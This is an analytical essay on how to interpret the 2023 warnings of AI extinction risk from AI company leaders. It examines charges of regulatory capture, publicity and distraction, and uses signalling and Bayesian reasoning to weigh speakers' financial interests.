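The political scientist Olaf Corry proposed another description, "riskification", in 2012. He distinguished a threat, which leads directly to harm, from a risk, which consists of conditions that make harm possible. If a river is about to burst its banks, the authorities evacuate the town as an emergency measure. If the town merely stands on a flood plain, they can take precautions such as restricting building and raising the embankments. These precautions may continue for decades without anyone suspending the normal rules.

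Altman's testimony fits this description well. He wanted thresholds, tests and audits for systems that did not yet exist, and he expected the rules to change as the technology did. Amodei's call for compulsory testing also fits, as does Hassabis's comparison with climate change, which was Corry's example. Senator Coons had suggested the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model at the May hearing, five months before Hassabis did, because he thought it had given governments a shared scientific baseline even when they disagreed about what to do.

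The extinction statement is harder to classify. It uses the language of risk, with "risk" appearing twice and "threat" not at all, and "mitigating" suggests management rather than defence. But it also mentions extinction and nuclear war, which are the kind of dangers for which governments make emergency plans.

Precaution also has a weakness when the harm is extinction. Engineers know how large a bridge's safety margin should be partly because other bridges have collapsed. There is no previous human extinction to learn from, and a safety margin is of little use if nobody can measure how close a system is to escaping control. Altman allowed for such uncertainty when he told Hawley that OpenAI might one day find something it did not understand and need to pause. A precautionary scheme would still need someone with the power to declare an emergency.

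In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) raise the opposite worry, that talk of risk can spread security measures further than talk of threats. A threat usually has a particular location, but the conditions for a possible disaster may be everywhere. Their example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could let small groups destroy civilisation, which led him to consider worldwide surveillance. A government that tried to remove every condition for dangerous AI might likewise end up watching chip buyers, researchers and ordinary programmers.

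### What happens when researchers count the words

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tested these categories on 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the news media. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Risk" occurred 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times. Passages about regulation mentioned risk 66 times and threat 7 times.

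The government texts differed sharply. In President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, about 20 per cent of the codings were for "regulation" and less than 2 per cent for "militarization". In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, about 3 per cent were for "regulation" and 11 per cent for "militarization", and the report mentioned China 696 times. Most of the scientific and technical texts presented AI as a danger to humanity as a whole. The two researchers classed the extinction statement as a threat-based macrosecuritization because its signatories named an existential threat, called for urgent action and went beyond ordinary risk management.

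That classification is right about the scale of the threat but doubtful about the rest, because the extinction statement gives no deadline and proposes no measures, ordinary or extraordinary. The same classification puts statements by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists, in the risk-based category. Yet one of them warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", which is at least as alarming as the extinction statement and more specific about time. The main difference is that the scientists also proposed research and international governance, so the extinction statement may look more like an emergency appeal only because its signatories left out the remedy.

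The sample has limits too. The researchers chose the texts themselves, and a 22-word sentence cannot provide the same kind of evidence as a long government report. They had no separate category for AI companies, so their results are of little use for comparing executives' language with scientists'.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked instead at what happens once governments adopt the language of danger. They mapped which words appear close together in official American, European and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most strongly associated with "health" in the European texts and with "robustness" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most strongly associated with "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use similar words but regulate AI as different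 things. Europe treats it as a product that needs a certificate, the United States as a system that should work reliably, and China as a service that must not disturb social order.

If they are right, agreement that "AI safety" is a global priority may mean very little. But their evidence is uneven. They counted words within a 15-word window that moved through the text, so a word used once would fall inside 15 windows. "Robustness" falls inside exactly 15 windows in the American texts, which suggests the finding rests on a single mention. The European link between safety and health is much better supported, with 715 shared windows. Guo and Zhang caution that officials may not enforce rules as written. They studied only official documents, so they can't show whether the company chiefs' warnings influenced any of them.

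### Who may speak for humanity?

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed different tests, which concern good faith in argument. On his account, a speaker who wants to reach an understanding claims that what he says is true, that he means it, and that he is right to say it under norms his listeners share. If he tries to get his way through authority or a hidden agenda instead, he is acting strategically.

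Critics of the extinction warnings have challenged all three claims. Some argue that the warnings must be false because a machine cannot have a mind like a person's, but a system would not need to be conscious to help someone make a virus or to pursue a harmful goal very effectively. Others doubt that the executives, who stood to profit, meant what they said. The third claim raises the question of what entitles a few people to speak about everyone's survival, which securitization theory tends to treat only as a matter of influence.

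Hobson and Corry think naming humanity as the thing to protect is already a political act. It treats people as one group, although some do far more than others to create the danger and some are more exposed to it. They add that powerful states have often used violence in the name of humanity or civilisation, and they fear that a "global security elite" could present its own interests as everybody's.

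This objection is weak against the warning. Extinction would kill the rich and the poor alike, so a speaker needs no mandate to say that it would be bad. The objection is much stronger against the remedies, which would give some people power over others. A licensing agency, for example, would decide who may build the most capable systems. When Booker asked about the concentration of power in a few companies, Altman replied that relatively few would be at the leading edge, and that one advantage of this was that regulators would have fewer to watch.

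Altman told Booker that society and governments as a whole should set the values built into AI systems. He went further in his written testimony, saying that everyone affected by the technology "should have a significant say in how AI develops further". He did not say whether they should be able to decide against developing it.

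## Were the warnings a bid for favourable rules or publicity?

Many critics thought the warnings served the interests of the three chiefs' companies, but they disagreed about how. Investors and supporters of open-source software accused the chiefs of wanting rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Several journalists thought the warnings were advertising. Researchers who studied the harm AI was already doing said that talk of extinction drew attention away from it. These charges require different evidence, and the first and last imply opposite aims, since a company would seek strict licensing to get more regulation but distract legislators to get less.

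### Rules that small companies can't afford

The charge of regulatory capture starts from the fixed cost of licensing. A licensed company must pay lawyers, testers and auditors, and the bill may be much the same whether it has a hundred thousand customers or ten million. Suppose two companies sell AI subscriptions for $200 a year, each subscription costs $150 to provide, and complying with the licence costs $10 million a year.

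| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Surplus before the licence | $500 million | $5 million |
| Cost of the licence | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost per subscriber | $1 | $100 |
| Surplus after the licence | $490 million | –$5 million |

The licence takes 2 per cent of the large company's surplus and puts the small one out of business unless it can double its subscribers. Each new subscriber brings in $50, so the large company needs 200,000 more to recover the $10 million it paid. It breaks even if two small companies close and all their customers move to it, and it is $5 million ahead if three close. A large company can therefore have a selfish reason to ask for a rule that costs it money, but only if the rule removes enough competition.

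After the May hearing, a commentary on the economics website Econlib argued that OpenAI could protect its profits more easily by having the government limit the number of competitors than by "costly, relentless innovation".

In June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the charge in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He divided the people calling for AI regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The economist Bruce Yandle had coined the phrase in 1983, after noticing that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays benefited both the Baptists, who argued for them on moral grounds, and the bootleggers, who gained customers. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI may destroy humanity, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He thought the bootleggers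 usually win, and gave the example of the big American banks, which grew much larger after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 to restrain them.

That example doesn't show that the law caused the banks' growth, and the law put its strictest requirements on the largest banks. Congress also relaxed the rules for many medium-sized banks in 2018. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed three months before Andreessen published his essay, so relaxing rules for smaller companies has risks too.

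The distinction between Baptists and bootleggers is still useful because it allows for a warning that is both sincere and good for somebody's business. Andreessen conceded that the Baptists may be right, and that questioning people's motives does not answer their arguments.

### LeCun's accusation and Hassabis's answer

On 29 October 2023, three days before the British AI Safety Summit, Yann LeCun of Meta named the three chiefs on X and accused them of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as Futurism reported. Earlier that month he had told the *Financial Times* that other companies wanted regulatory capture "under the guise of AI safety".

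LeCun was mainly worried about open models, which anyone can download and alter. According to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, he feared that regulators would drive them out of existence and leave a few companies on the American West Coast and in China in control of AI. Even a free licence could have this effect if it required developers to supervise how their models are used. No open model could qualify, because a developer cannot supervise what strangers do with it on their own computers.

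Hassabis replied two days later that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said, and denied that Google DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He listed three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by "bad actors", and the longer-term difficulty of controlling AGI. He wanted to discuss regulation early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". This explained why he thought rules were necessary, but necessary rules could still favour his company.

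Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and had taught Altman at Stanford, made a similar charge in the same week. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) included two replies. Musk said the risk came from supercomputers costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". Hinton called the charge a conspiracy theory and said his own case did not fit it, since he had left Google in order to speak freely.

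Hinton's reply counts against the claim that technology companies invented the fear. It is a weaker defence of the executives, because Andreessen would call Hinton a "Baptist", his term for a sincere believer, and Hinton's sincerity is little evidence of theirs.

The people making this accusation also had commercial interests. LeCun worked for Meta, which released its Llama models for anyone to download. Gizmodo's *Meta's AI guy* summed up his position as a plea not to regulate Meta because its technology wasn't good enough to deserve regulation. Ng ran a fund that started AI companies. Andreessen's firm invested in AI start-ups, but TechCrunch had reported in April that it was also buying shares in OpenAI, which would presumably have been part of any cartel.

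### What Altman offered to exempt

The best evidence against the charge of regulatory capture is Altman's own proposal. He told Senator Ossoff that a new law should not stop the work of "smaller companies, open source models, researchers", according to Hendrix's transcript of the May hearing. He said a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model would be the easiest to define, but he preferred one based on what the model could do. OpenAI repeated the exemption in its essay on superintelligence six days after the hearing.

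GeekWire reported that Altman also told Booker there should be "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors". In the example above, an exemption would spare the small company its $10 million bill, while the large one would still pay and gain no customers.

The exemption would not help a small company that wanted to build a frontier model, because the company would need a licence before the model earned any income. But the cost of training would already be a much larger obstacle than the fee. In April 2023 Altman said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so a $10 million licence would have added less than a tenth to that. Delays in licensing could do more damage than the fee, and so could an agency that was free to refuse applications without giving good reasons.

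The exemption also protects open models only while they lag behind. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, with more computing power than the threshold above which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". LeCun therefore had reason to worry even if Altman was sincere about sparing open source. Altman had added that smaller developers would still have to "comply with things".

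A remark by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gives the critics some support. In March 2023 he predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. But when he explained why OpenAI was keeping the details of GPT-4 secret, he said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Fortune (2023) quoted both remarks in an article about the investor Bill Gurley's warning of regulatory capture. Sutskever was talking about OpenAI's own secrecy, not legislation, but he admitted that the company had mainly commercial reasons at the time for a policy it could also defend on safety grounds.

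Blumenthal raised a form of capture that no exemption can prevent. He reminded the witnesses that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger". He also said that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without enough money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around 'em". If the only people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, an agency may have to rely on those companies to tell it what to test and what counts as a pass. The companies could then shape the rules without keeping anyone out of the market.

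### A product powerful enough to end the world

The publicity charge is that warning of extinction makes a company's technology sound extraordinarily powerful, which may attract customers, investors and engineers. The *Los Angeles Times* columnist Brian Merchant argued in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI" was good marketing for a man like Altman. The newspaper's *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) quoted the line again on the day the extinction statement appeared.

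Other reactions that week were blunter. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, called the statement "a 'look at me' by software people" and said that global warming and nuclear weapons were the real risks. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted her and said that technology companies had long used fear as a marketing tool. Popular Science raised the same suspicion in its headline, *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023) reported that in June LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous".

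Andreessen, who had accused the executives of wanting a cartel, also accused them of boasting. He quoted a remark he attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann about Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He thought this explained why people building and funding AI kept saying how dangerous it was.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists several ways in which talk of extinction can help a company. Such talk makes the technology seem sophisticated and the jobs seem important, and it encourages investors who expect AI to be extremely powerful. The paper points out that newspapers gain too, because frightening stories attract readers. Some of the journalists who complained about the hype were therefore working for businesses that profited from it.

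Critics had already accused OpenAI of seeking headlines in 2019. That February, it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT's models, because it feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. The decision did make headlines. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its caution may have been genuine, but by 2023 the company had learned that announcing a danger attracts attention.

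There is much less evidence that the warnings brought in money. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed people and its success caused both the investment and the fear. The dates fit this explanation. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, four months before the extinction statement.

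Altman also did not talk up GPT-4 at the Senate hearing. His most serious warnings were about systems that did not yet exist, which makes them poor advertisements for a chatbot, though they could still appeal to investors interested in what OpenAI might build later.

The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz also noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque, and wondered whether its campaign was connected with the executives' calls for regulation. The Center's largest publicly known donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave it about $5 million in 2022. The foundation's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. This connects the Center's funding to an AI company, although the foundation had funded research on the dangers of AI for years before Anthropic existed.

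### Looking away from present harms

The charge that the warnings were a distraction came mostly from researchers who had spent years documenting what AI was already doing to people. Timnit Gebru had helped lead Google's research on AI ethics until she was forced out in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, which she had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others. When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors replied that the harm came from companies' current use of automated systems, and cited the exploitation of workers and the theft of data.

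They had particular cases in mind. *Time* had reported in January that a contractor for OpenAI paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid them. Artists had begun to sue the makers of image generators for training on their work without permission, and novelists sued OpenAI that summer.

At a conference in June, Gebru questioned the credibility of people who had praised AI's potential and then began warning about it. She called the extinction story a diversion by people investing heavily in AI companies. Bender wrote in July that extinction worried members of the elite more than bias did because they were unlikely to suffer from AI until everyone else had.

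Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argued in May that the corporations controlling AI were a greater danger than any machine becoming conscious. She also objected when Hinton said that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own, because the existing harms fell hardest on people who already had little protection. An April report by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that Whittaker had co-founded, traced many of these harms to the few companies with enough data and computing power to build large models. It recommended requiring companies to show that their systems were safe, rather than requiring the public to prove them harmful. Altman's proposed tests followed a similar principle, but he wanted them only for the most powerful models.

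Altman wanted no licences for the systems OpenAI was then selling, which makes the charge that the warnings were a distraction more than a complaint about newspaper coverage. The exemption counters the accusation that he was trying to crush small competitors, but it also let OpenAI ask for regulation in public while its own products went without a licence. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson accused the company of "regulatory disinformation" in May 2023. Bristow and colleagues quote another critic who complained that, while everyone discussed a machine destroying the world, "we're not talking about humans being underpaid".

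LeCun made this charge as well. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported that he, too, said the real risks were worker exploitation and data theft. Authors had sued Meta in July over the books it used to train Llama.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues, a group made up mostly of philosophers, set the charge out as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

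- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the debate while they call for self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

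The paper examines whether each supposed effect happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. It finds most of these links unsupported. Executives were prominent in 2023, but they usually are, because they have money and power. Politicians also continued to address present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on faked images and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk.

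They also question the assumption that one danger can gain attention only at another's expense, since someone who becomes worried about extinction may start to worry about AI in general. But they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a regulator who fears bias might concentrate on cleaning up training data, which would do little to stop a system escaping control.

The analysis is careful, but it states the distraction argument in a form that is easier to refute than it should be. The first premise asserts all four effects, so it is false if any one of them is missing, whereas a critic needs only one effect strong enough to cause a distraction. The analysis partly makes up for this by examining each effect separately. Much of the evidence also comes from 2024, after the period the critics were complaining about, and it can't show how much more legislators would have done about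 bias or copyright if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

However, the May hearing supports their conclusion, because Altman and the senators spent most of it discussing present risks. Survey experiments have since found little sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

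The British summit that November is better evidence for the critics, because its organisers did concentrate on extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. Their reply is reasonable, although governments choose which summits to hold.

### Why did most of the technology giants dismiss the danger?

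Most heads of the largest technology companies dismissed the danger of extinction or ignored it. If fear of extinction were good for business, they should have been spreading it. By late 2024, Musk was the only one of them who had explicitly said that AI could end humanity. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was among the sceptics, and his company's market value still rose about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

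This is strong evidence against a conspiracy by the whole technology industry. It is weaker evidence about the three companies whose chiefs gave the warnings, because their businesses differed from those of Nvidia, Meta and Amazon. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to train a model, so it could lose customers if licensing reduced the number of developers. Meta earns its money from advertising and gives its models away. Amazon rents out computers that other companies use to run their models. None of them could expect licensing to remove enough competitors to make up for its cost, so the capture theory predicts that they would play the danger down.

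Microsoft fits the theory less well. It was entitled to a large share of OpenAI's profits, so it would have gained from anything that protected or advertised OpenAI, yet Satya Nadella said he was not worried about AGI. At Google, Hassabis signed the extinction statement and Sundar Pichai did not, although both worked for the same shareholders.

More recent disputes also follow commercial interests, but only roughly. In 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta argued that American developers should release open models, while Anthropic, which had never released one, declined to endorse the idea. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported that OpenAI still kept its best models closed. OpenAI nevertheless signed a letter in favour of open models and asked for federal rules that would avoid "entrenching incumbents", although the capture theory implies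 that it would side with Anthropic.

Another reply to the critics is that some of these men warned about extinction before they had anything to sell. In 2011, when DeepMind was a year old and had no product, Shane Legg, who co-founded it with Hassabis, said AI was his number one risk for the century. Altman blogged about the dangers of superhuman AI in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. That June he joked that AI would probably end the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

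A founder without a product still has to attract money and staff, though, and the danger of AI was part of the pitch to at least some backers from the start. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first, according to emails made public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who was frightened of AI and distrusted Google, became one of OpenAI's main donors. DeepMind's early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was also worried about extinction.

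The early warnings are strong evidence against the claim that the leaders wanted favourable rules. In 2011 and 2015 no government was considering a licence for advanced AI, and neither man had a market position to protect. The warnings are weaker evidence against the claim that the leaders wanted publicity, because a warning could already help a founder raise money. But warnings helped raise money from people like Musk and Tallinn because they shared the fear, and a founder who shared it too would have said much the same things.

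### Cigarettes and reactors

Companies accused of selling something dangerous have usually denied it. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls that the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 to discuss the growing evidence against smoking. They decided to keep asking for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. He adds that the nuclear industry always minimised either the risk of an accident or its likely size. AI executives, by contrast, volunteered that their product might destroy civilisation.

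Kayser-Bril, of the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, sees the warnings as a cleverer way of avoiding regulation. He argues that the executives made existing harms look small by comparison and presented themselves as the only people able to control the technology. He points to Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, who repeated the extinction statement in a September 2023 speech, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted, and later pressed for a weaker AI Act.

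The history of the Act does not fit this very well. Three months after her speech, the EU agreed on the law, which included rules for AI in hiring, policing and credit, and for general-purpose models like OpenAI's. The Commission proposed delaying many of the law's requirements only in November 2025, when European leaders were more worried about competitiveness than extinction. Kayser-Bril also says that official documents from before 2023, including American ones from 2016, never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. But the Obama White House's main report on AI that year described a scenario in which superintelligent machines leave humans extinct. It advised that such concerns should have little effect on current policy.

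Smokers can protect themselves from cigarettes by quitting, but a ChatGPT subscriber who learns that some future model may kill everyone is no safer for cancelling. An AI company can therefore give this warning without losing many sales. Admitting that its current chatbot gave dangerous medical advice would lose the company more sales, and would be closer to the admission that cigarette companies avoided. This difference weakens one defence of the executives, which is that cigarette companies and reactor builders would also have frightened the public if doing so were profitable.

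Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, did eventually ask for regulation, supporting the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's best-selling brand, because restrictions on advertising and new products would make it harder for them to catch up. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids supported the same bill because it expected the law to reduce smoking.

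## How much should a listener believe a speaker who profits from the danger?

When Philip Morris backed the 2009 tobacco law, nobody had to rely on the company's word that smoking kills, because doctors had been publishing the evidence for half a century. Listeners in 2023 had no such research on AI and extinction, only arguments and the word of people who understood the technology, so it mattered what those people stood to gain. A speaker's profit is a reason to trust a warning less, but not to believe the opposite. How much less depends on whether the profit gives the speaker a reason to exaggerate the danger or to play it down.

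### What each man owned

Altman told Senator Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, which was true of shares he held directly. In May 2026 he testified in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of enriching themselves by abandoning the company's charitable mission. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that he confirmed an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he used to run. According to AIChief's *Sam Altman*, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out that Altman had not told the Senate about this interest. Altman replied that people understood what it meant to be a passive owner of venture funds, and Molo asked whether Kennedy had struck Altman as a very sophisticated investor.

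The size of Altman's interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator is not public. Willison (2026) quotes the blogger John Gruber, whose unnamed source put Y Combinator's whole stake at about 0.6 per cent of OpenAI, worth more than $5 billion. Only part of that can be Altman's, and he has called his exposure a "tiny, tiny sliver".

His investments in companies that deal with OpenAI are easier to measure. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) described a court document listing nine of them. The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion, a fusion power company that has agreed to supply OpenAI with energy. Altman first invested in Helion in 2015 and asked OpenAI's board to explore working with it in late 2022, some months before the Senate hearing. He testified that he took no part in the 2024 agreement on either side. He had also controlled OpenAI's Startup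 Fund, but he testified that this was temporary and that he never received money from it (Lopatto, 2026).

The jury rejected Musk's suit that month (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had been candid with the Senate. Kennedy had heard that Altman earned enough for health insurance, which gave him little reason to suspect that Altman had a fortune invested in companies that might profit from OpenAI's growth.

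Amodei's interest is simpler and much larger. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) found that each founder held about 240 million shares. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, which would make such a holding worth about $21 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave Amodei with roughly $4 billion. He had much less at stake in 2023, when the Google investment that Hawley asked him about implied that all of Anthropic was worth at most $3 billion.

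Google reportedly paid £400 million for DeepMind, and Hassabis was an Alphabet executive by the time of the warnings. Alphabet did not publish his pay, since American companies have to disclose it only for a few top officers. Most of Alphabet's revenue came from advertising, so a licence for advanced AI would have made less difference to its value than to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. But Hassabis's own position at the company depended on AI.

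The leaders could gain power as well as money. When an interviewer asked Altman whether he did the job for power, he said that would be "closer to true", as Dina reported in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (2026). Anthropic's founders can give away most of their wealth and still keep control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company the founders own, that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters but no right to profit.

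### When talk is cheap

Owning part of an AI company gives a speaker a reason to want it to prosper, but it does not show that the speaker gains when people fear its products. Only the second interest matters for judging a warning.

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel concluded in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that "cheap talk" can convey less the further apart the interests of speaker and listener are. Cheap talk means messages that the speaker loses nothing by sending and the listener cannot check.

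In their best-known example, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, and the listener knows only that every value is equally likely. Applied to AI, the number is the danger, and the listener is a senator who wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The speaker wants rules that are stricter by 0.1, perhaps because they would hurt his competitors. If the senator believed his figures, he would always add 0.1, so she cannot take them at face value.

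He can still credibly tell her whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If he says "low", she sets the rules at 0.15, the midpoint of 0 and 0.3. If he says "high", she sets them at 0.65, the midpoint of 0.3 and 1. When the danger is exactly 0.3, he would like rules of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. He prefers 0.15 when the danger is lower than 0.3 and 0.65 when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie. But she can't tell from "high" whether the danger is moderate or catastrophic.

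If the speaker wanted rules only 0.01 stricter than the listener did, he could credibly use seven grades of warning. If he wanted them at least 0.25 stricter, he could tell her nothing credible, and she would do best to ignore him.

The direction of the gap matters as well as its size. Suppose the speaker wants rules 0.1 *laxer* than the senator does, because rules cost him money. The dividing line moves up to 0.7, and she responds to "high" with rules of 0.85. A warning therefore justifies stricter rules when it comes from a speaker who would rather not be regulated than when it comes from one who wants his rivals regulated.

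LeCun and Andreessen assumed that AI executives wanted more regulation than the danger justified, but they may want less. A company that builds advanced AI collects much of the profit if all goes well, while everyone shares the loss if it doesn't, so its chief executive has a reason to play the danger down. He also has a reason to be honest, because he would die in an extinction too, whereas a cigarette manufacturer can avoid the harm of his product by not smoking.

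### What makes a signal costly?

A speaker can be more convincing if he does something that would not be worth doing if he were bluffing. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) illustrates this with education. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one 1, but employers cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able worker, who finds studying harder, 1.

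If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, the able worker spends 0.75 on education and keeps 1.25, more than the 1 he would earn without it. The less able worker would spend 1.5 and keep only 0.5, so he goes without. Employers can then rely on the diploma as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

A financial sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if it would cost a bluffer more than an honest speaker. Altman gave up a lot of money by going without shares. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* gives some idea of how much, by reporting the size of co-founder Brockman's stake. But Altman would have given up the same amount whether or not he believed AI was dangerous. Going without shares gave him less reason to mislead people, but it didn't show that he meant his warnings.

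Altman's lack of equity in OpenAI did not make people trust him for long. He told *Vanity Fair* that having no equity had proved "trust-destroying" because most people do not think that way. When listeners cannot see why someone would work for so little, they look for a hidden payment, and in Altman's case they found Y Combinator and Helion. Amodei's pledge to give money away has the same limitation as Altman's lack of equity as a signal that he believes his warnings, because it would cost him as much if AI were harmless.

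Delaying a profitable model would be better evidence of a leader's sincerity than signing the extinction statement, which required little sacrifice. A delay would lose the company sales whether or not its leader believed in the danger, but a leader who did would think it made people somewhat safer, while one who was bluffing would gain only publicity.

### The criminal who wanted tougher courts

Psychologists have tested whether listeners take a speaker's self-interest into account. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave school pupils a newspaper interview in which either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal argued for either stronger or weaker courts. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

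Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied why this kind of effect occurs in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). Students read a politician's argument for protecting the environment from a polluting company. Some had learned that he had a pro-business background or was addressing a pro-business audience, and others that his background or audience was environmentalist. The students who had expected him to side with business considered him less biased, and his argument changed their opinions more.

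Eagly, Wood and Chaiken also distinguished two reasons for distrust. *Reporting bias* means the speaker may be unwilling to say what he thinks, and *knowledge bias* means his background may have distorted his view. Most critics of the AI chiefs alleged reporting bias. Knowledge bias, which can make even a sincere speaker wrong, may be the bigger problem, because people who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely than others to found AI companies, and they then hire colleagues who agree with them.

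These experiments measured what persuades people and did not test whether they were right to be persuaded. The pupils in 1966 also knew that a criminal would gain from lenient courts, whereas Altman's listeners disagreed about whether he would gain from regulation. Durbin, who was struck that companies were pleading for regulation, seems to have thought the request went against their interests, as a criminal's call for tougher courts would. Andreessen would have seen it as a request for rules that would hurt Altman's competitors.

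### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much the speaker's interest should matter. Suppose a listener starts with a 10 per cent belief that the danger is serious, and that a speaker will warn with probability 0.8 if it is. The listener's revised belief then depends on how likely the speaker is to warn if the danger is not serious. Say that probability is 0.4 if the speaker gains from warning and 0.1 if he loses by it.

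It helps to imagine 1,000 such cases, 100 of them with a serious danger.

| | Warning pays | Warning costs |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings where the danger is serious | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Warnings where it is not | 360 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Belief after a warning | 80 ÷ 440, about 18% | 80 ÷ 170, about 47% |
| Belief after silence | 20 ÷ 560, about 4% | 20 ÷ 830, about 2% |

The same warning justifies a much larger change of mind when the speaker loses by giving it than when the speaker gains. A warning that benefits the speaker is twice as likely to be given if the danger is serious as if it is not, while one that harms the speaker is eight times as likely.

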